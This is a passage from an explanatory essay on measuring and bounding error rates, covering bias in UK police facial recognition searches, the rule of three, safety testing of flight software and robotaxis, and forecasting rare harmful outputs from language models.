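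Error rates in real searches could be considerably higher than in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but a security camera may catch a blurred face from above. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search many more chances to find a stranger who looks like the suspect.

### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by raising the match threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed the increase the following month, according to Wilding and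 Boffey, while Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* places both the increase and the reversal in November 2024.

Few people outside the police and government knew about this at the time. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the laboratory's findings did not become public until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

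DESIblitz quotes Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, as saying that police made the reversal "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The Home Office says that trained staff check every match, and that this reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. The technology can also help to identify missing or dead people. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, notes in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that the technology has also reduced the need for police to circulate suspects' pictures in the media.

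The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch accepts that such searches may have a place if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints. It objects to police knowingly using settings that are more likely to misidentify women, Asian people and Black people, and to police searching millions of custody images that it considers unlawfully held.

The fall from 56% to 14% is weaker evidence for the police case than it may appear. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches return a possible match, but not all possible matches are correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If police images were like the volunteers' photographs, and the police raised their threshold by a similar amount, most of the lost leads would have been false. But a true match scores lower when the picture is poor, so the stricter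 setting may also have lost many real suspects. To find out, police would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct.

An intermediate threshold might have kept most of the benefit. At 0.85 in the laboratory's test, the system still found 97.4% of true matches, and the false positive rate for Black women was 1.2% instead of 9.9%.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the system found over 99% of true matches in the laboratory's test. According to the table, the system found that many only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office is right, the false positive rate for Black women at the setting police use was roughly 10% or more in the test. The Home Office says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", which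 is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### How human review works in practice

Police procedure requires several checks before anyone acts on a match. A specially trained operator compares the faces and passes a likely match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again and has to look for other evidence. A match counts as intelligence, so it can suggest a line of enquiry but cannot establish who someone is.

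These checks could make a large gap tolerable. If reviewers dismissed 98% of false matches in every group, about 0.2% of searches for absent Black women would lead police to pursue the wrong person, instead of 9.9%. The rate would still be about 100 times that for white women, because review would reduce both rates by the same proportion. If reviewers found one group's faces harder to tell apart, they would widen the ratio.

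The laboratory's test excluded the reviewers' decisions, so it didn't measure how well they do this. The task is harder than comparing two random faces, because the system has already selected the people who look most like the suspect. As with the referral rule, the benefit of passing a case to a person is limited by that person's judgement.

HMICFRS inspected seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published its findings that November. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match, but some less experienced ones did not. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". The database also still held some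 photographs that police should have deleted, so searches could return people who should not have been in it.

A Home Office survey of 779 database users, 13% of those eligible, points to the same weakness. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. The Home Office had earlier described training as one of the main safeguards against the bias.

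Police also have trouble checking their own searches. Each force has to audit 1% of its search records. LBC, citing the inspectorate, reports that two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had appointed no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 submitted incomplete figures or none.

The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but poor records make this weak evidence that none occurred. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Big Brother Watch points to wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, including that of a man police held for nine hours, but does not attribute them to the bias in this algorithm.

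### What counts as equitable

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Performance does not vary between demographic groups, for example because there are no false positives at the threshold in use.
- Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
- The variation is "inconsequential for the data subject in the operational setting".

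The condition of no variation is clear but narrow. At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec algorithm met it for false positives but not for misses. Anyone who calls a system equitable on this ground therefore needs to name both the type of error and the threshold.

Statistical significance depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the gap. The laboratory treated a gap as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. At 0.90, the system missed 17.0% of true matches for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5.1% of the time, so it narrowly fell short of significance. The smaller gap between Black and white subjects, about four percentage points, was significant because those groups had more people. A developer could therefore meet the condition by testing too few people.

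This weakness affects the case for the replacement algorithm. The Home Office has chosen Idemia's MBSS for a new national face-matching service. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it has "no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* makes the narrower claim that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. If police later choose a looser setting to get more leads, as they did in 2024, that result will no longer apply. LBC reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still on trial, and the inspectorate wants the national service running by December 2027.

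The condition about consequences comes closest to a tolerance based on error costs. It does not require identical error rates, so it would allow the photo app's gap of 100 seconds a year. It protects people better than a limit on expected cost in one respect. It concerns the consequences for the person in the database, so a police force could not excuse a wrongful arrest by pointing to the crimes it had solved.

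But applying the condition requires evidence about what happens after a match. The Home Office in effect argues that the gap matters little because people review each result. To establish this, police would need to know how often reviewers dismiss false matches in each group and what happens to the people whose false matches they miss. The laboratory did not study this, and the inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the technology. The condition also leaves open who decides what is inconsequential. An officer might say that nothing happened to someone who was ruled out after appearing on a list of candidates, but that person might disagree on learning that police had considered them as a suspect in a rape case.

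### A threshold from another algorithm

A finding of equitability applies only to the algorithm and threshold tested. Essex Police used live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force cited a test of a different vendor's algorithm to support its choice of threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different face recognition algorithms are not directly comparable. One vendor's software may give a pair of faces a score of 0.6, while another's gives the same pair 0.8. Even a small difference in threshold can matter. In the laboratory's test of Cognitec's algorithm, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 raised the overall false positive rate from 0.2% to 13.1%. A team that borrows a threshold from another system cannot know whether its own false positive rate will be closer to 0.2% or 13.1%.

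The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its deployments by March 2026 after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. To justify a new threshold, the force would need to test its algorithm on pictures from its own cameras, with enough people from each group to detect a gap that mattered.

### Why fairness measures conflict

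People might want to equalise more than error rates. An officer looking at a match wants to know how likely it is to be right, and would like that likelihood to be the same whoever is in the picture. A system generally cannot equalise both error rates and this likelihood when prevalence differs between groups. For a police search, prevalence is the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database.

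Suppose a system finds 99% of true matches and has a false positive rate of 2.7% in every group. Police have arrested more people from group A, so the person sought is in the database in 40% of searches for group A but only 10% for group B. Per 1,000 searches, group A has 396 correct matches and about 16 false ones, so 96% of its matches are correct. Group B has 99 correct matches and about 24 false ones, so only 80% are correct. Officers should therefore trust a match less when it concerns group B, even though the error rates are equal.

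The link between these quantities is

> false positive rate = odds of prevalence × false matches per correct match × share of true matches found

To raise the share of group B's matches that are correct to 96%, the system would need a false positive rate of about 0.45% in that group, one-sixth of the rate in group A. If two groups differ in prevalence, at least one other term must differ too, unless the system produces no false matches or no correct ones.

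Much the same conflict arises for scores that give a probability. In a calibrated system, the average score in a group equals the prevalence π. If the average score is *a* for positive cases and *b* for negative ones, then π*a* + (1 − π)*b* = π, which rearranges to

> *b* / (1 − *a*) = π / (1 − π)

Two groups with the same *a* and *b* must therefore have the same prevalence, unless the system is perfect and gives every positive case 1 and every negative case 0. When prevalence differs, a calibrated but imperfect system must give the two groups different average scores for their positive cases, their negative cases, or both.

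This result does not justify the gap in the Police National Database, where Black women had many more false positives than white women. The laboratory measured false positives only in searches where the person was absent, so differences in prevalence cannot explain the gap. The gap also gives officers less reliable matches for Black women. At a threshold of 0.80, if the person sought were in the database in 10% of searches, a match would be correct about 99% of the time for white women and 53% for Black women.

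Prevalence may be low in practice because of how forces use the database. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, staff at London's Metropolitan Police said they search the national database only after the force's own system fails to find a match. Those searches are likely to include fewer people whom police have photographed before, so a larger share of the matches will be false.

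Error costs can help decide which gap between groups to close first. When police search a database for a suspect, the people with the most to lose from an error include innocent people in the database, so police should prioritize the gap in false positives. When police are trying to identify a body, a false match means some extra checking, but a miss can leave a family without news for years, so the gap in misses matters more and the same database may need a lower threshold. With a sepsis alert, a gap in misses would mean that one group goes without timely treatment more often. If doctors instead discuss a predicted risk with each patient, it matters more that the number is accurate for every group.

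A more accurate system can reduce all of these gaps at once. When errors remain, the conflict is a reason to choose between measures, but it does not justify accepting a poor algorithm when a better one is available.

### Is discrimination a matter of cost?

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". His objection applies to the whole approach of weighing the harm from errors against a system's benefits. If a gap in error rates is only one more harm to weigh, then enough solved crimes could justify any amount of unequal suspicion. On a rights-based view, people are entitled not to be treated worse because of their race or sex, and benefits to others do not cancel that entitlement. The harm also goes beyond the hours someone spends in a police station,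 because people who know that the system is more likely to pick out someone like them may reasonably feel that the police regard them as lesser citizens.

British law reflects much of this view. With few exceptions, the Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone less favourably because of race, whatever the benefits. A rule that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage is also unlawful, unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A single match threshold for all searches is such a rule. Deciding whether it is proportionate involves weighing benefits against harms, but the police have to justify the disadvantage, which will be hard if a less harmful setting would work nearly as well.

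Public bodies must also have due regard to equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force had to check even though the court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, and so there was no extra harm to include in a calculation of error costs.

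The two views lead to the same conclusion in many cases. Under both, a large gap that brings no benefit is unacceptable, and a less biased algorithm is better if it finds as many suspects. Police must also test the system they use, so they can't rely on a threshold taken from another vendor.

People who think only in costs disagree with defenders of rights when the harm is small or the benefit is large. If a gap between groups wastes only a few seconds, someone who thinks only in costs can ignore it, but a defender of rights may object if it repeats an old insult. Someone who thinks only in costs can also accept a serious gap if the system prevents enough crime, but a defender of rights will not accept that catching more burglars makes it fair to put more innocent Black women under suspicion.

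In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut their false positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of true matches found would have fallen only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The change looks worthwhile on error costs alone, but police would then apply different rules to people because of their race and sex, which could itself be unlawful.

Equal rates are not enough on a rights-based view either. Police could close the gap by making the system wrongly return more white people, but this would help nobody. Most defenders of rights would reject it, so they too must consider how much harm a system does as well as how that harm is distributed.

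One way to combine the views is to set the largest gap the use may have, then choose the system with the lowest expected cost within that limit. Investigative value could then influence the choice between acceptable systems, but could not justify exceeding the limit. Police who wanted to relax the limit would have to show how many real suspects the looser threshold finds and how many innocent people it puts under suspicion. The inspectorate's findings suggest that many forces could show neither.

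## How many test cases a low error rate requires

A limit on an error rate, whether for everyone or for one group, is useful only if someone can show that the system stays within it. A few hundred test cases may be enough when errors are common, but when errors are rare, a test can finish without any, and the testers then have to work out how high the true rate could still be.

### The rule of three

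Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of passing one case is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run without failures, testers can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

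> upper 95% bound on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because a series of operations had no complications. After 30 such operations, the complication rate could still be about 10%.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per second |
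|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

These are minimums, because one failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. A system also needs a true failure rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If that rate is exactly at the limit, the system will finish the test without a failure only 5% of the time. At half the limit it passes 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit 74%.

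### Why ten times the harm needs ten times the tests

If a risk budget *B* has to cover every miss from a use, the highest permitted miss rate is *B* / (*N* × π × C_FN), where *N* is the number of decisions, π the prevalence and C_FN the cost of a miss. Putting this rate into the rule of three gives

> failure-free positive cases needed ≈ 3 × *N* × π × C_FN / *B*

If a miss becomes ten times as harmful and the total harm allowed stays the same, the permitted miss rate falls to a tenth and the number of test cases needed rises tenfold. The same happens if the system makes ten times as many decisions.

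Suppose the earlier hypothetical classifier, which makes a million decisions a year at a prevalence of 1%, has a total budget of 10,000 units. If a miss costs 100 units, the permitted miss rate is 1% and 300 positive cases are enough. If a miss costs 100,000 units, the permitted rate is 1 in 100,000 and the test needs 300,000 positive cases, as many as occur in 30 years of use. Testers who sampled the classifier's cases at random would have to label 30 million to find that many positives.

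The number of tests rises in proportion to the cost of an error only if the total harm people accept is fixed. People may accept less total harm from deaths than from delays, and a tenfold increase in the cost of an error then requires more than ten times as many tests. Human review reduces the number, but someone has to test the reviewers as well.

### What 3,914 searches without a false match establish

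At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory found no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were absent from its database. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/3,914, or about 0.08%. UK forces run about 25,000 searches a month, so that rate would produce about 19 false positives a month. The forces appear to use a looser threshold, at which false positives were common enough in the test to measure directly.

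The bound of 0.08% is too low, because the searches were not independent. They used repeated pictures of 401 people, and someone who resembles a stranger in one picture will probably resemble the same stranger in another. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports a false positive rate of 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would produce. The searches therefore provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If that is also true at a threshold of 0.90, the bound rises to about 0.3%, or 75 false positives a month. In the worst case, where all of a person's pictures succeed or fail together, the test has only 401 independent cases and the bound is 0.75%.

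The size of the database matters even more, because the real one is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If each additional photograph adds the same small chance of a false match, the bound of 0.08% becomes about 8%, or nearly 2,000 false positives a month. This estimate is rough because the mix of people in the database also affects the rate.

The figure of 19 a month could also be too high, because it is based on the assumption that none of the people sought are in the database. If half of them are, the figure falls to about 10, although a search that finds the right person can also return innocent people.

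Showing that the error rate is low for each group separately requires many more cases. If each volunteer contributed about the same number of searches, the 60 Black women in the test account for just under 600. With no failures in 600 searches, their false positive rate could still be as high as 0.5%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.08% for each of the six combinations of ethnicity and sex would take about 23,500 searches in total, six times as many as the laboratory ran. Dividing each combination into the laboratory's four age bands would make 24 groups and raise the total to about 94,000.

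Even then, each bound would have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of six independent bounds is wrong could reach 26%. To be 95% confident in all *k* bounds at once, testers can replace the 3 in the rule with ln(*k*/0.05), which is 4.8 for six groups. The six groups together then need almost ten times as many test cases as a single overall bound.

The laboratory recruited similar numbers of people from each group, which kept the test manageable. If testers had instead sampled arrests at random, only about 1% would have been of Black women, so the test would have needed about 390,000 searches to include 3,914 for Black women.

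### The limits of testing in safety engineering

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested recognition systems on this scale. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before it failed. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

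Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same level of assurance in 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Many recognition systems fall between these cases, because they can process stored images much faster than new ones arrive. But testers have to know the right answer for every image, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking answers can take longer than producing them.

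Reaching a very low failure rate by repairing each fault that testing finds can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

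*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why repairs bring less and less improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures rarely, and each repair removes less risk. In the paper's data from a command and control system, increasing testing almost twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

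They give a simple formula for what a tester can expect after a period *t*₀ without failures, starting from no knowledge of the system:

> chance of surviving a further period *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

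Littlewood and Strigini show that requirements at this level are reasonable, even though they can sound absurd. A rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Some complex products achieve extremely low failure rates, but their makers can demonstrate this only afterwards, from the records of many copies in use.

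Engineers therefore support most claims of extreme safety with analysis as well as tests, and the analysis may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting such claims are often wrong. Even a small chance of a mistake can raise the expected failure rate far above the stated one. Suppose an analysis gives a failure rate of once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that a mistake hides a true rate of once in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then about once in ten million hours, a hundred times the stated rate.

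### How many miles a driverless car needs

Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match this rate. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would then pass half the time.

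A clean record answers only the easiest question, as Kalra and Paddock's figures for 95% confidence make clear.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without failure to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
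| Miles to show a rate 20% lower, if it is | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Precise estimates need so many miles because their precision depends on the number of failures observed. The margin of error on a count of *x* failures is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. The mileages in the bottom row give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%. If the improvement is only 5%, detecting it in the death rate takes 215 billion miles. The human benchmark can also change during testing. Between 1994 and 2013, the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

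Demanding proof before release can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock warn that a test can fail to detect a real improvement in safety, and people who could have travelled in safer cars would then continue to die in ordinary ones. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone, and recommend pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

### What robotaxi mileage showed by late 2026

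Robotaxi companies have since collected much of the evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no fatal crashes. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's miles also come from several software versions and particular cities, while the death rate for human drivers covers every road in the country.

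Crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four metropolitan areas and years. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

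A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles means about 64 crashes. A count of 64 has a 95% interval of roughly 49 to 82, so the true reduction in crashes is probably between 60% and 76%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The interval does not cover errors in deciding which crashes to compare. Robotaxi companies must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police. The institute's researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies and estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The criticism is fair, but the selection would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the true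 number of comparable Waymo crashes were twice the number counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

Differences in driving conditions are harder to dismiss. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and that the cars did not use highways. Low speeds make injuries less likely whoever is driving. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, so a sober and attentive driver would be a much tougher standard. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

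Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers agree with the independent result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes than human drivers and an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims are a separate check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

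The available figures on the most serious crashes come from Waymo itself, which reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is so small that the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right. For all crashes with injuries, Waymo's figures imply about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026, which narrows the range to roughly 79% to 84%.

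By late 2026, there was good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed and injured people less often than average human drivers on the same streets. There was still too little data to tell whether they also caused fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Other companies are even harder to assess because they have to report crashes but not miles driven.

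### Ways to need fewer tests

Developers can run fewer tests if they assume something about the system or the world. The smaller number is enough only if the assumption is true, which ordinary testing often cannot confirm.

Concentrating tests on dangerous conditions can reduce the number of tests the most. Suppose a car is allowed to fail on at most one trip in a million, and a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000. Three hundred staged tests without a failure would show that the car fails in at most 1% of such encounters, which adds at most one failure per million trips. Showing that the car meets the limit through ordinary driving would take three million trips without a failure. But staged tests are enough only if the developers know how often children run out and have good evidence that the car is safe on all other trips. If the car fails on one in 100,000 of those other trips,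 its overall failure rate is about ten times the limit even if it never fails when a child runs out. Developers may also leave a dangerous condition off the list of those to test. A list based on the same assumptions as Uber's software would have missed the situation that killed the woman in Tempe.

Simulation makes dangerous events cheap to repeat. Developers can make rare events more frequent than in real traffic and then correct for this by multiplying each simulated failure by a weight:

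> weight = real frequency of the event / simulated frequency of the event

If the car in front brakes suddenly 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is right on average if the real frequencies are known, the simulation includes every kind of event that can cause a failure, and the simulated car fails where the real one would. A danger that the simulation generates too rarely may not appear at all, and the estimated crash rate will then be too low.

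*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic to estimate crash rates. In about 6,000 test episodes, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The software received perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so the test covered how it planned movements but not recognition errors. A rate of one crash every 240 miles is easy to measure, but software as safe as a human driver would crash about once in 540,000 miles, and a simulation without weighting would need millions of miles to establish that.

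Testers can also use evidence from before the test. In Bayesian statistics, they describe what they already believe about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the results. Testers with good reason to trust a design then need fewer new tests, but the reason must be strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that testers can conclude after 1,000 hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours only if they essentially believed it before they started. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it succeeds again is only (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, if nothing else is known. That calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

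Testers who claim to know nothing about the failure rate still have to choose a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when a test finds no failures. In the police test, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average of about 6 false positives a month at a threshold of 0.90. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 3. The rule of three gives 19, but that is an upper bound, and using it as the expected number would exaggerate the harm. Winkler and colleagues argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that testers should use all the information they have.

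Back-up systems could reduce the required testing even more. If two systems each fail on one case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one case in a million. Testers could then support the one-in-a-million claim with about 3,000 failure-free tests of each system, instead of three million of the pair. Under the same assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate that a majority vote among three programs that each fail once in a million runs would fail about three times in a trillion runs.

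The assumption that failures are independent is the weak point. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. When run on a million inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes another's failure on it more likely, even if the programmers never met. A person who reviews a machine's output, such as a police officer checking face matches, may have trouble with the same cases as the machine.

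Testers cannot confirm that two versions fail independently without doing the testing that independence was meant to save. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A 100-year test of the pair would probably not reveal this. Engineers sometimes use a back-up so simple that it may have no relevant faults. If the main system fails on one case in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the back-up has a relevant fault, the chance that both fail is at most about one in a million, provided the two uncertainties are independent. Evidence for the 1% figure has to come mainly from proof and inspection of the simple design, because a short test cannot establish it.

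### Forecasting rare failures of language models

The gap between testing and use is particularly large for language models. A developer may test a model on thousands of requests before release, and users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from a small test. The same request can produce different answers, so each request has some probability of producing a harmful one. A test that records only pass or fail doesn't capture this probability. The paper's method estimates it for each request and examines how the largest probability grows as the test includes more requests.

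In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in ten million chance of producing instructions for a weapon. The highest chance is one in a million among 1,000 requests and one in 100,000 among 10,000. None of these requests would be likely to produce the instructions in an ordinary test. If the pattern continues, however, the riskiest of ten million requests will produce them about once in every 100 attempts. Applied to the same test, the rule of three would give only an upper bound and would not show that the highest chance grows with the number of requests.

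Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The method assumes that the pattern among the riskiest test requests continues among much rarer ones, and that users will send the same kinds of request as those tested. The second assumption fails when a user deliberately searches for a harmful answer, because risky requests may then be far more common than in the test.

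### When the tests no longer represent the use

All these calculations, including the plain rule of three, assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. Strigini writes that conclusions from driverless cars' accident-free miles likewise depend on "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

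Dataset shift can make a bound wrong without any sign in the test results. Suppose an obstacle detector passes 3,000 tests without a miss, which bounds its miss rate at 0.1%, but only 30 of those tests took place in snow. Those 30 tests alone are consistent with a miss rate in snow of up to about 10%. If the car moves to a place where 20% of encounters happen in snow, misses in snow could push the overall rate to 2%, twenty times the original bound. Another 30,000 tests in clear weather would not change this, but passing 300 in snow would reduce snow's possible contribution to 0.2%.

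Robotaxi results also vary by place. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin sample was small and the company was still testing there, so the result may be due to chance. But a city considering robotaxis cannot assume it will get Phoenix's result, however many miles the cars have driven in Phoenix.

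A change in the system has the same effect as a change in its surroundings. Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. Waymo's miles with older software therefore support a claim about the current version only to the extent that the updates made nothing worse. If a developer updates a system every month but needs a year of failure-free operation to support a safety claim, no version will run long enough to complete the test.

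## How much validation is worth its cost

The rule of three gives the number of test cases that a limit requires, but it does not account for their cost. Value-of-information analysis can help whoever pays for them by estimating how much the results are likely to improve a decision. It counts only the harm that a test can be expected to prevent by changing what people do.

### Perfect and imperfect information

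Suppose a hospital thinks an alert has an 80% chance of preventing 10 units of harm a year and a 20% chance of causing 20. The expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 units a year, so on present evidence the hospital should use the alert. If the hospital could first learn whether the alert would help, it would use it only in that case, and the expected gain would be 0.8 × 10, or 8 units a year. Knowing the truth is therefore worth the extra 4 units a year.

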